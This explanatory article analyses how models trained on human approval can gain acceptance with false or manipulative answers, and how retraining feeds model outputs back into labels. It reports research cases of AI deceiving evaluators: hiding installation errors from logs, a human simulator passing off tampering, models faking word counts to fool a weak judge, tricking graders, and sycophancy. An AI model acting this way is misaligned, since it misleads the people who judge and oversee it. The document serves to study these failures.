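# How models trained on human approval can manipulate their judges, and how retraining feeds their answers back into the labels

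## Training a model on human judgements

A large language model is a program that writes text one word fragment at a time, using probabilities it has learned from a very large body of human writing. This first stage makes the model fluent and gives it information, but it teaches only which text tends to follow which. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which people judge the model's answers and the developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones the judges liked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and much of the helpfulness of chatbots such as ChatGPT comes from it.

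The method relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which they often can. When they cannot, a model may gain approval with a false but convincing answer, and training then makes such answers more common. A related problem arises when people judge new answers after months of reading old ones from the same model. Part of what they believe now comes from the model, but the next round of training uses their judgements as if they were independent human opinion. The extent of both problems depends on exactly what the training rewards and what a recorded human judgement measures.

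### The training cycle

Someone asks the model a question, and it produces one answer or several different ones, since it picks its words partly at random. A person, the judge, reads the output and accepts it, rejects it, rates it or picks the better of two answers. The developer stores this verdict, called a label, with the question and the answer. Once the developer has collected enough labels, a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it (often billions of them), so that future output fits the labels better. The developer then deploys the adjusted model, people ask it new questions, and their reactions become the next labels.

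OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for its GPT-3 model to imitate. The contractors then compared the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and those comparisons guided the rest of the training. After training, the contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. InstructGPT models were also more truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, they made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The answers people prefer are evidently also the true ones much of the time, which is why the method works.

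Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT were between outputs of models trained only by imitation, so it went through little of the cycle of labelling and retraining. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) names three schedules for this cycle. In offline RLHF, developers collect all the labels on answers from the starting model and then train. In periodic RLHF, they collect some labels, train, and collect the next batch on answers from the new model. In online RLHF, they adjust the model after every small batch, which in the paper's experiments meant 64 prompts. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a periodic scheme, in which the company mixed new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new set of models on all of them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human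 Feedback* (2023) gives a week as the typical interval for such work.

Some companies now retrain much faster, with customers as the judges. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain of Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept or pass over its suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. In 2026, Cursor reported that the full cycle takes about five hours for a second model, Composer. ChatGPT users also supply labels through their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI uses in shaping its models, according to its 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

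Retraining means repeatedly training a model, deploying it and training on the new data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) treats this loop as unavoidable in real-world learning systems, because people react to what a model tells them. Drivers jam the route a traffic app recommends, and users click on whatever a platform ranks highly.

### Predicting a label, or earning a good one

Labels can train a model in two quite different ways. In supervised learning, the model guesses the label, and training reduces the gap between the two. Suppose 100 judges read an answer, and 70 accept it (label 1) while 30 reject it (label 0). If the model guesses 0.7 for every label, its total squared error is 70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7² = 21. A guess of 0.8 gives 22, and a guess of 1 gives 30. The average label always gives the smallest error, and training does not favour a high average over a low one.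 If a tenth of judges accept an answer, the best prediction is 0.1.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer, the label serves as its score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model can word its answer in three ways, which 40%, 70% and 90% of judges would accept. A perfect predictor outputs 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the three versions, whereas a model fully optimized by reinforcement learning always writes the third.

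Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people have time to read, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the judges. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents this as a division of labour: the reward model learns what people want, and the other model learns how to achieve it. The reward model is itself a supervised learner. It gives each answer a number r, and the standard formula turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

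P(judge prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until its predictions fit the judges' choices. In the basic update rule of Asghari and colleagues, the answering model then learns from the difference between each answer's predicted chance of winning and one half. Answer A gets +0.23 and becomes more likely, B gets −0.23 and becomes less likely, and a further term keeps the model close to a running average of its recent versions. If judges regularly fall for a certain style of answer, an accurate reward model gives that style a high score, because it is trained to predict what judges will choose.

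Developers can also train without a reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, adjusted the answering model directly on conversations marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The best version Asghari and colleagues could build without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method, though a larger AI model stood in for the human judges in those trials. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation under any of these methods because they attribute it to flaws in the feedback, which they expect a stronger training method to exploit more effectively.

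Engineers tend to say that a model trained on human labels learns to solve some underlying problem, using helpful data that people supply. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, preferred a blunter description. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, a post on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, he wrote that the learner is "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly". He granted that both descriptions fit the same software, but his has the advantage of raising the question of what the evaluator is rating.

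### What a label records

Suppose someone asks a model when the town library closes on Saturdays. The library closes at five, as posted on the door. The judge has not been there for a year and would have guessed six. The model answers that the library closes at eight because it extended its weekend hours in the spring. This is false but plausible, and the judge now believes it.

A label for this question could record the truth (five), what the judge believed before reading the answer (six), or what the judge believes after reading it (eight). Ordinary training data are of the last kind, because nobody can rate an answer without reading it. The stored label is "accepted", just as it would be if a librarian had approved a correct answer, so it doesn't show that this answer was wrong.

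The damage is harder to spot when the label allows only yes or no. The correct label for "eight o'clock" is no, and the judge believed that too before reading, but said yes afterwards. With only two possible values, at least two of the three (the truth, the earlier belief and the verdict) must always agree, so a developer who compares only one pair can easily miss the disagreement.

The judge's earlier belief is not a reliable standard either, because six was also wrong. If the model had answered five and attached a dated photograph of the notice, the judge would have moved from a false belief to a true one, and the label given after reading the answer would have been better than one given before. How an answer changes someone's mind matters, but an assistant that never did so would be of little use, since people mostly ask questions because they do not know the answer.

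### Manipulation and persuasion

An answer manipulates a judge when it changes the judge's verdict by a route that does not track truth. A route tracks truth if it would have led to a different verdict if the facts had been different. The photograph tracks truth because the notice on the library's door would be different if the library closed at eight. The remark about extended hours does not, because the model could have written it regardless of what was on the notice.

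Suppose that, without any persuasion, judges accept 40% of true claims about closing times and 40% of false ones. If a confident tone raises acceptance of both to 70%, the model has gained approval, but the judges are no better at telling true from false. If a photograph raises acceptance of true claims to 95% and cuts acceptance of false ones to 5%, the judges have changed their minds a great deal, and for a good reason. The clearest case of legitimate persuasion is a mathematical proof that the reader can check line by line. A false theorem has no valid proof, so a reader who checked its supposed proof would be persuaded only if they made a mistake.

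Under this test, even a true answer can be manipulative. If the model gives the right closing time but supports it with an invented rule about public libraries, the judge is right only by luck. Trust is a less clear case. A judge who accepts an answer because the model has usually been right about such things is relying on a signal that tracks truth to some degree. How well it does so depends on how good the model's record is and whether the question resembles earlier ones.

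"Changes" also needs a point of comparison. In AXRP's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), the researcher Scott Emmons explains how he and his co-authors handled this for a related idea, deceptive inflation, in which an AI makes a person think that things are going better than they are. Their definition compares the person's belief with what that person would have believed if the AI had followed some reference behaviour. This separates the AI's effect from errors the person would have made anyway. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that comparing people with their earlier selves works less well, because people change their minds without any manipulation, often for the better.

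Carroll and colleagues found no agreed definition of manipulation by AI. They sorted the existing definitions by four elements: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it does harm. The truth-tracking definition requires none of these. Manipulation need not be hidden, since Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, observe that guilt trips are a classic form of it, and the victim can often see what is going on. Harm depends on what people do afterwards, and the label is false whether or not someone wastes a journey by going to the library at seven.

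People are most reluctant to give up the requirement of intent. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective. They use the notion to separate accidents from a systematic pattern, but training can produce a systematic pattern without planning. Suppose a model that chooses its words partly at random sometimes mentions extended hours. If judges accept answers with the remark more often, each update makes it a little more likely, and after thousands of updates the model nearly always includes something of the kind. No step required the model to represent the judge's beliefs or to aim at changing them. A capable model might do that as well, and its answers would then fall under the same definition.

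Intent would also be hard to establish. The tests that Carroll and colleagues review mostly require knowing what the system expects its actions to cause, and language models do not store such expectations in a form that is easy to access. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the designers' intentions, or at whether they could have foreseen the effect, much as negligence law does.

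### Where the worry came from

The worry predates chatbots. In the 2010s, Christiano was looking for ways to build a safe AI out of a machine that answers questions. In Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, he considered asking the machine which action its user would think best after very long reflection. One problem was that nobody could carry out that reflection, so nobody could check the machine's answers or train it on real examples. This pushed him towards supervised and reinforcement learning on judgements that people could make. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that consults a person on a tiny random fraction of its decisions and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Christiano also called this arrangement counterfactual oversight.

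He warned quite early, in Arbital's *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, that a system trained by reinforcement has an incentive to find the answers that score highest "rather than answers which are actually good", and that such answers might exploit the judge's misconceptions or biases. He did not think the problem was fatal. His main hope was that other AI systems could warn the judge, since pointing out a trick seemed easier than carrying one out.

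Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes this feedback loop. A machine learns to predict a person's carefully considered answers, and the person consults the machine while working them out. Christiano noted that a search for the best answer might turn up one that was "very persuasive without being accurate". He also described an extreme case in which an answer causes whoever reads it to give that same answer to every further question, so that the machine predicts its user perfectly. He thought this unlikely, and expected that people could guard against milder versions by checking their own reasoning in great detail.

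Kumar (2016) records in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* that by September 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI risk, had listed a $50,000 grant for Christiano's work on counterfactual oversight. Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to experiments with simulated robots and Atari games from 2017 onwards, and its use on language models to 2019. Also in 2019, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, pointed out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that people working on question-answering machines and those working on human oversight had arrived at the same idea under different names.

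## How a false answer wins acceptance in one round

A model can learn to give false answers from a single batch of labels if judges accept some falsehood more often than the true answer the model could have given instead.

### The acceptance objective

Write q for a question and a for an answer. If the judge can only accept or reject, reinforcement learning moves the model towards answers with a high value of

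A(q, a) = P(the judge accepts a after reading it, given q)

whereas the developer would usually want a high value of

T(q, a) = P(a is true, given q)

Tone, length and the judge's earlier opinions affect whether an answer is accepted (A) but not whether it is true (T). This hardly matters when the judge can look up the answer, because nearly all the answers they accept are true. When the judge can't, a false answer may be more likely to be accepted than any other answer available to the model. A judge who accepts 85% of false answers still steers training towards the truth if they accept 95% of true ones, because the direction of training depends on how the two rates compare.

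Suppose judges can check the answers to 70 of 100 questions but not the other 30. An honest model answers all 100 correctly. Judges accept 95% of its answers to the questions they can check but only 60% of the rest, where the truth is often complicated or unwelcome. A second model gives the same answers to the 70 but tells welcome, confident falsehoods on the 30, and judges accept 85% of those falsehoods.

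| | Accepted of the 70 | Accepted of the 30 | Accepted in all | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 | 100 |
| Flattering model | 66.5 | 25.5 | 92 | 70 |

The flattering model gets 7.5 more acceptances than the other model, but its accuracy is 70% instead of 100%. A developer who tracks the acceptance rate sees an improvement. Spot checks on the 70 checkable questions don't reveal the errors, because both models answer all of those correctly.

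Judges could reverse this result by exposing about nine of the thirty false answers. If they exposed a share d and accepted 85% of the rest, falsehood would earn 0.85 × (1 − d), which drops below the honest model's 0.6 once d passes 29%. Accepting more of the true answers would also reverse it, since the example depends on both kinds of mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that wrongly accepted answers usually do more damage than wrongly rejected ones. Consistently rejecting right answers tends to slow learning, while wrong acceptances that follow a pattern give the model an error to exploit, which can make its performance stall or collapse.

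A judge can also look reliable before training and fail during it, because training changes which answers the judge sees. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature on which the odd answer scores very highly, which gives rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.88. But the odd answer has the highest reward, so strong enough optimization makes the model give it every time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

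Agreement with the questioner is probably one such feature. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the bias comes from the raters and optimization amplifies it. Under light optimization, whether training favours agreement depends on an average that gives lopsided comparisons more weight, so a narrow majority for agreement may not be enough. Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons, but prefer correction by 95 to 5 in a tenth. In log-odds, the scale used by the standard reward formula, the first nine add up to +1.8 and the tenth is −2.9, so the average favours correction. Raters who strongly reject a few bad cases of flattery can therefore offset a mild general preference for it.

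A model may also give welcome answers simply because it lacks the facts. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a judge who reads answers from two systems, only one of them well informed, and tries to reward the informed one. If the reward followed the judge's belief about which system was informed, the uninformed system would gain by moving towards moderate answers, which are more likely to fit what the judge knows. The paper also finds an equilibrium in which the judge chooses which system to reward in a way that counteracts this incentive.

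### The intended and the instrumental policy

Developers choose training data, and training results in a policy (a rule for producing answers) that fits the data. They rarely get to choose directly between an honest model and a flattering one. Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) describes two policies that might result from training.

He imagined training an AI to do some job, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The question-answering training would use only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI then buys a stock because it predicts a merger, its owner would want to hear about the merger. The intended policy is to report what the AI has learned, including the predicted merger. The instrumental policy is to give whatever answer scores well. It produces true answers as long as those score best, so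 an AI could follow it throughout training without giving a false answer.

Christiano gave two reasons why training might find the instrumental policy, which he explained more fully in an earlier post, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*. One is that labels contain predictable errors. Suppose people label answers about events they have partly seen on video, and regularly overlook a certain kind of blackmail. A model that predicts the labels will score higher than an honest model, which loses points whenever it reports such a case. Christiano argued that if developers keep collecting these labels and do nothing about the mistakes, training will end up at the instrumental policy, however strongly it favoured honesty at first. Random mistakes, such as a judge hitting the wrong button one time in twenty, do not have this effect, because neither policy can predict when they will happen.

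His other reason is that the AI can reuse machinery it already has. To predict events in a world full of people, an AI must predict what people will say and write, including the labels. It can therefore score well in training by using the same machinery to predict the labels. To answer honestly, it may have to build a new way of translating its internal picture of the world into ordinary language.

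A commenter on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* added that wording has the same effect, because a true answer can be worded in many ways, and a model that must match the wording a person would have chosen needs a fairly good grasp of how people think. Christiano agreed that the training needed changing and suggested penalizing a model only when its answer is unambiguously worse than another, though he thought this still left a lot of problems.

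### The diamond vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating a building full of sensors and mechanical devices. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show afterwards. People judge some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the sequence whose video that model rates highest. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by whether the video shows the diamond in place at the end. A sequence that tampers with the camera, or swaps the diamond for a fake, also ends with a picture of a safe diamond.

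The predictor could hardly have foreseen that picture without representing the tampering somewhere in its computations. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether developers could train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from those computations. Developers can train it only on cases where people are confident of the right answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. An honest reporter uses the predictor's computations to determine where the diamond is, and reports it. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

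*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a formula for what an idealized person would answer. Let s be the full state of the world, O(s) what the person would observe in that state, and ω what they do observe. Then

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The person narrows the possible worlds down to those that fit ω, weighs them by probability, and answers on that basis. When people can check a question, all the worlds that fit ω have the same answer to it. The person then gives the true answer, and so does an honest reporter with an accurate predictor. Training adjusts a reporter where its answers differ from the labels, and on these questions neither reporter's answers do. A million more checkable questions would not separate them. They part only when one picture fits two worlds, as in this case from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*:

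| Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is it still there?" | Honest reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | No |

Better-informed judges would help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having the same person stage the break-ins and label the results, since whoever planned a trick can recognize it when onlookers can't. Suppose a person could find a hundred flaws in the camera's software, and the planner used one of them. An onlooker who had thought of only three others would miss it, so a reporter that imitated the onlooker would now lose points. But a reporter that imitated someone thorough enough to look for all hundred would lose none, even though it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

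In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems that hold for any evaluator, human or not. They call an AI robustly capable if it finds the best policy for its objective under any change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable AI ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to classify computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to recognize either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. In the second case, it would classify code as correct when the bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find.

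The theorem about error-free labels assumes that training does not favor any robustly capable AI over another, and it does not establish how often the bad outcome would occur. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and the optimists' case relies on this difference.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Judges often see less than the model does, even without any tampering. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer may never see the web pages it drew on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when this limited view is the only problem. It assumes a judge who has fixed preferences, forms a belief about what happened from what they can see, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief.

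Let G be the true value of a course of events, and G_obs its value as it appears to the judge. The judge's overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Averaging over everything a policy might lead to gives its true value J, its apparent value J_obs and its average errors, and these fit together as

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Ordinary RLHF maximizes J_obs, the policy's apparent value. A policy shows deceptive inflation, which Emmons described, if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's, which means that it gives up too much true value to keep the judge better informed. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire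 weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The main theorem covers cases where the same events always look the same to the judge. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the judge. Compared with the best policy, the selected one has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger. This difference can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls, so the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

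In one example, an assistant installs software and the judge reads only the log. Installing a driver is worth 1 point. The assistant can stop there or try to install another program, CUDA, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also keep error messages out of the log, but hiding a failure subtracts another point. The log then shows only the driver, as it would if the assistant had stopped there.

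Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a judge who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant has hidden a failure. An open failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the judge can see that. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the judge averages this with the 1 point for stopping and gets −2. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the true value by one point but raises the judge's estimate by two. The right half of the table shows a case where CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and the judge is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

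| Policy | True value (CUDA works 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent value | True value (CUDA works 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the policy of hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation. RLHF would stop favoring this policy if the judge's suspicion rose above five-sixths. In the second case, suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. The assistant should stop after the driver, but the judge would see stopping as a cover-up, so RLHF selects an open attempt that will probably fail. In simulations with an artificial judge, training settled on exactly these policies.

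Lang and colleagues also tried building the judge's beliefs into the calculation, so that training could account for what the judge had not seen. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four of their test settings, and the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. It failed in the first case above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the judge would value each. The correction also requires a table of probabilities describing the judge's beliefs, which nobody has outside a simulation.

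The gap between J and J_obs would vanish if the judge knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because the judge would then know how often short logs hide failures. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. They also assume that the judge's observations depend only on what happened, and set aside cases such as an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the money is growing. Chatbots are closer to the savings example, since they write the text that their judges read, so the theorem probably understates the problem for them.

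### Whether honesty is easier to learn

Christiano wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that many optimists expected to find some way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly. One argument for this is that honesty is simpler. An honest reporter needs a dictionary between the AI's concepts and human ones, whereas a human simulator seems to need a complete model of how people reason. If training favours simple solutions, and developers add a penalty for complexity, training should produce the honest reporter.

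Christiano and colleagues reply that the size of the simulator depends only on how complicated the human picture of the world is, while the dictionary grows as the AI's picture becomes more complicated. It is easy to work out the number of people in a room from a model that tracks solid objects, and much harder from one that tracks atoms or fields. At some point the dictionary becomes larger than the simulator.

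The simulator may also add far less complexity than it seems to, because the AI already has a model of people. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* illustrates this with invented figures, starting with a world model of a trillion bits that both policies share. The instrumental policy might need another 1,000 bits to pick out the part of the world model that predicts the labels, and the intended policy another 10,000 bits to translate the world model into language. Honesty is therefore simpler only if the translation takes fewer bits than pointing to the AI's existing model of people, which is a much harder condition to meet than taking fewer bits than the model itself.

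Honesty may do better when policies are compared on speed. The predictor has already computed what happened, so an honest reporter can look up the result, while a simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for each question. Christiano and colleagues found that this advantage could disappear if the training questions required little reasoning. They could not rule out that honesty would be faster on a cleverly chosen set of questions.

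Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, an OpenAI post, that telling the truth is easier than making up an elaborate lie. They train models to follow an answer with a confession, a separate report on whether the answer did what it was supposed to, and reward the confession only for honesty. Even if a dishonest confession would fool the judge half the time, honesty gets more reward as long as the model can produce an honest confession that the judge will confirm more than half the time.

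One experiment used a weak judge that was bad at counting to score writing tasks that prescribed the number of words in each sentence. Models learned to fool it by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count, and the judge got worse at noticing violations. The same judge also scored the models' confessions about whether they had followed the instructions, yet their accuracy rose during training and eventually came close to 100%. Admitting to a wrong word count takes little effort, and even a poor judge can confirm the error once the model has pointed it out.

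This is good evidence for faults that are easy to demonstrate, but it depends on the same comparison of acceptance rates as before, which can also favour the lie. In one of Barak and colleagues' examples, a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes its tests and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it does better by tricking the grader. On the 30 uncheckable questions, a true answer has a 60% chance of acceptance and a false one 85%. Confessing could also lower a model's chance of acceptance if the fault were subtle. Suppose a judge would notice the fault unaided one time in a hundred, but would misunderstand an honest account of it and mark it down one time in ten. The model would then do better not to mention the fault.

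Even where honesty is the simpler policy, predictable errors in the labels can outweigh that advantage, because the advantage is fixed and the errors add up. Suppose Christiano's illustrative figures are swapped, so that honesty takes 9,000 fewer bits to specify. Suppose also that an honest model gives each mistaken label a probability of about one in a thousand, while a simulator predicts it with near certainty. If the learner weighs simplicity against fit in the standard way, each such label penalizes the honest model by about 10 bits, so 900 mistaken labels in a set of a million, an error rate of less than 0.1%, cancel its advantage.

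## How retraining makes labels depend on the model's earlier answers

So far, training has changed how often a model gives each answer, while the share of judges who would accept that answer has stayed the same. Once people use the model every day, that share can change too, because the people who label answers for the next round of training have read the previous model's answers.

A model estimates the probability that a certain town hall burned down in 1911. 100 people read the estimate, and each records whether they believe the claim. Suppose 20 would believe it if the estimate were 0, and 80 would if it were 1. The developer trains a new model to predict these records and deploys it, and another 100 people read the new estimate before recording what they believe. Each training step is ordinary supervised learning. Nobody checks the town's archives, so whether the hall actually burned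 down affects the training data only if it affects what people say they believe.

### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this kind of loop into machine learning theory. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges the risky ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's next batch of data therefore depends on the model it used, and if it trains a new model on that batch, the data change again.

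A model is stable, or a fixed point of retraining, if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model. A model is optimal if its error on the data it produces is lower than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would produce.

A simplified version of the paper's coin example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.3 × (f − 0.5), where f is the forecast probability of heads. A forecast of 0.643 is stable, because the coin then lands heads 64.3% of the time. But a forecast of 0.75 has a slightly lower average squared error (0.225 against 0.230), even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Ordinary retraining does not search for such forecasts, since each round takes the latest data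 as given, but other kinds of training might.

Developers can check for stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that optimality is much harder to establish, because it depends on how people would have responded to every other possible model. When the data are people's opinions, neither property requires the model to be right about the world.

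### One claim over many rounds

The simplest version of the loop comes from Hardt. If h is the deployed model's prediction, the average label is

average label = s + βh

Here s is the stable signal, the part of the label that does not depend on the model, and β is the feedback coefficient, the amount by which the average label moves when the prediction moves by one unit. In the town hall example, s is 0.2 and β is 0.6. Trained on these labels with squared error, the next model will predict their average:

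h(next) = s + βh

Starting from 0, the predictions are 0.2, 0.32, 0.392, 0.435, 0.461 and so on. They stop changing when h = s + βh, which gives

h = s / (1 − β) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

The prediction's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each round, so after ten rounds the prediction is within 0.003 of 0.5. If the first model predicted 0.9 instead, the predictions would also move toward 0.5, with 0.74 and 0.644 in the next two rounds.

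At that point the model correctly predicts that half of the people will accept the claim, so it would be perfectly calibrated in any test against fresh labels. Yet only 20 people in 100 accept the claim when the model gives it no support. Of the other 30, 12 accept it because the model has learned from the first 20, about 7 more because it has learned from those 12, and so on.

Whether those 30 are a distortion depends on what people would have believed without the model. If an estimate of 0 doesn't change people's views, 20% would have accepted the claim unaided, and the loop has more than doubled that. But people might take a low estimate as evidence against the claim. Suppose half of them would have accepted it unaided, and that they give their own view a weight of 40% and the model's a weight of 60%. The average label is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6h, the same formula as before, and the loop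 settles at the 50% who would have accepted the claim anyway. Labels from people who have not seen the model's answer could distinguish the two cases, but predictions and labels from inside the loop can't, because they follow the same formula in both.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result about when retraining settles down. Let ε be how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit, L how strongly the training signal reacts to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. If the error curve is smooth enough, retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

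εL / γ < 1

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most this quantity. For a single prediction trained on squared error, L equals γ and ε is the size of β, so the condition is simply that β lies between −1 and 1. When the condition fails, retraining can jump back and forth for ever. Most later work on convergence has made a similar assumption about how sensitive the data are, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

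The theorem does not directly cover language models, because a neural network's error does not curve upwards in the way the theorem requires as its parameters change. Hardt avoids this problem by tracking the predictions instead of the parameters, but has to assume that training finds the best possible prediction every time. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, explains that the basic theory also assumes the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use. Someone who has read a chatbot's answers for six months may well respond differently from someone who first used it this morning, so real labels probably keep changing for a while after each release.

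### Claims that persuade unequally

Suppose the claim about the town hall is true and a second claim, about a secret tunnel under the river, is false. Only 5 people in 100 accept the tunnel claim when the model gives it no support, so s is 0.05. But it makes a good story and nobody can check it, so the model's support has more influence, and β is 0.9. The tunnel claim settles at 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, the same value as the town hall claim.

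| Round | True claim (s = 0.2, β = 0.6) | False claim (s = 0.05, β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

After one round, the model's probability estimate for the true claim is four times its estimate for the false one, but by the fortieth round the two are almost equal. The early models were better than the later ones, even though each new model fitted the latest labels as well as it could. A developer who tested the loop for five rounds would see both estimates rising, with the estimate for the true claim still well above the other.

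The false claim can also overtake the true one. The fixed point is the stable signal multiplied by 1 / (1 − β), which is 2.5 when β is 0.6, 10 when it is 0.9 and 12.5 when it is 0.92. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.92 would raise the tunnel's fixed point from 0.5 to 0.625. When feedback is strong, small differences in persuasiveness can matter more than large differences in what people would have said by themselves, so it is important to estimate β accurately.

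Hardt's paper briefly covers the case where β differs between items. Retraining still converges as long as every β is small enough, but the stable predictions may no longer be proportional to the stable signals. The paper's more optimistic conclusion, that retraining preserves the ranking of items, depends on β being the same for all of them.

### Answers that confirm themselves

If β is 1 and there is some stable signal s, no fixed point exists. If s is 0.2, each model predicts 0.2 more than the last: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1. A share of people cannot exceed 1, so the formula must stop applying by then, and the model's prediction ends up at 1, which means complete certainty.

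If β is 1 and there is no stable signal, every prediction is a fixed point. If the model predicts 0.1, a tenth of people accept the claim, and if it predicts 0.9, nine tenths do. These are self-confirming answers, which people accept because the model gave them. Christiano's extreme case, an answer that makes its reader repeat it, has this form. The labels agree with whatever the model predicts, so they contain no information about the claim, however many are collected.

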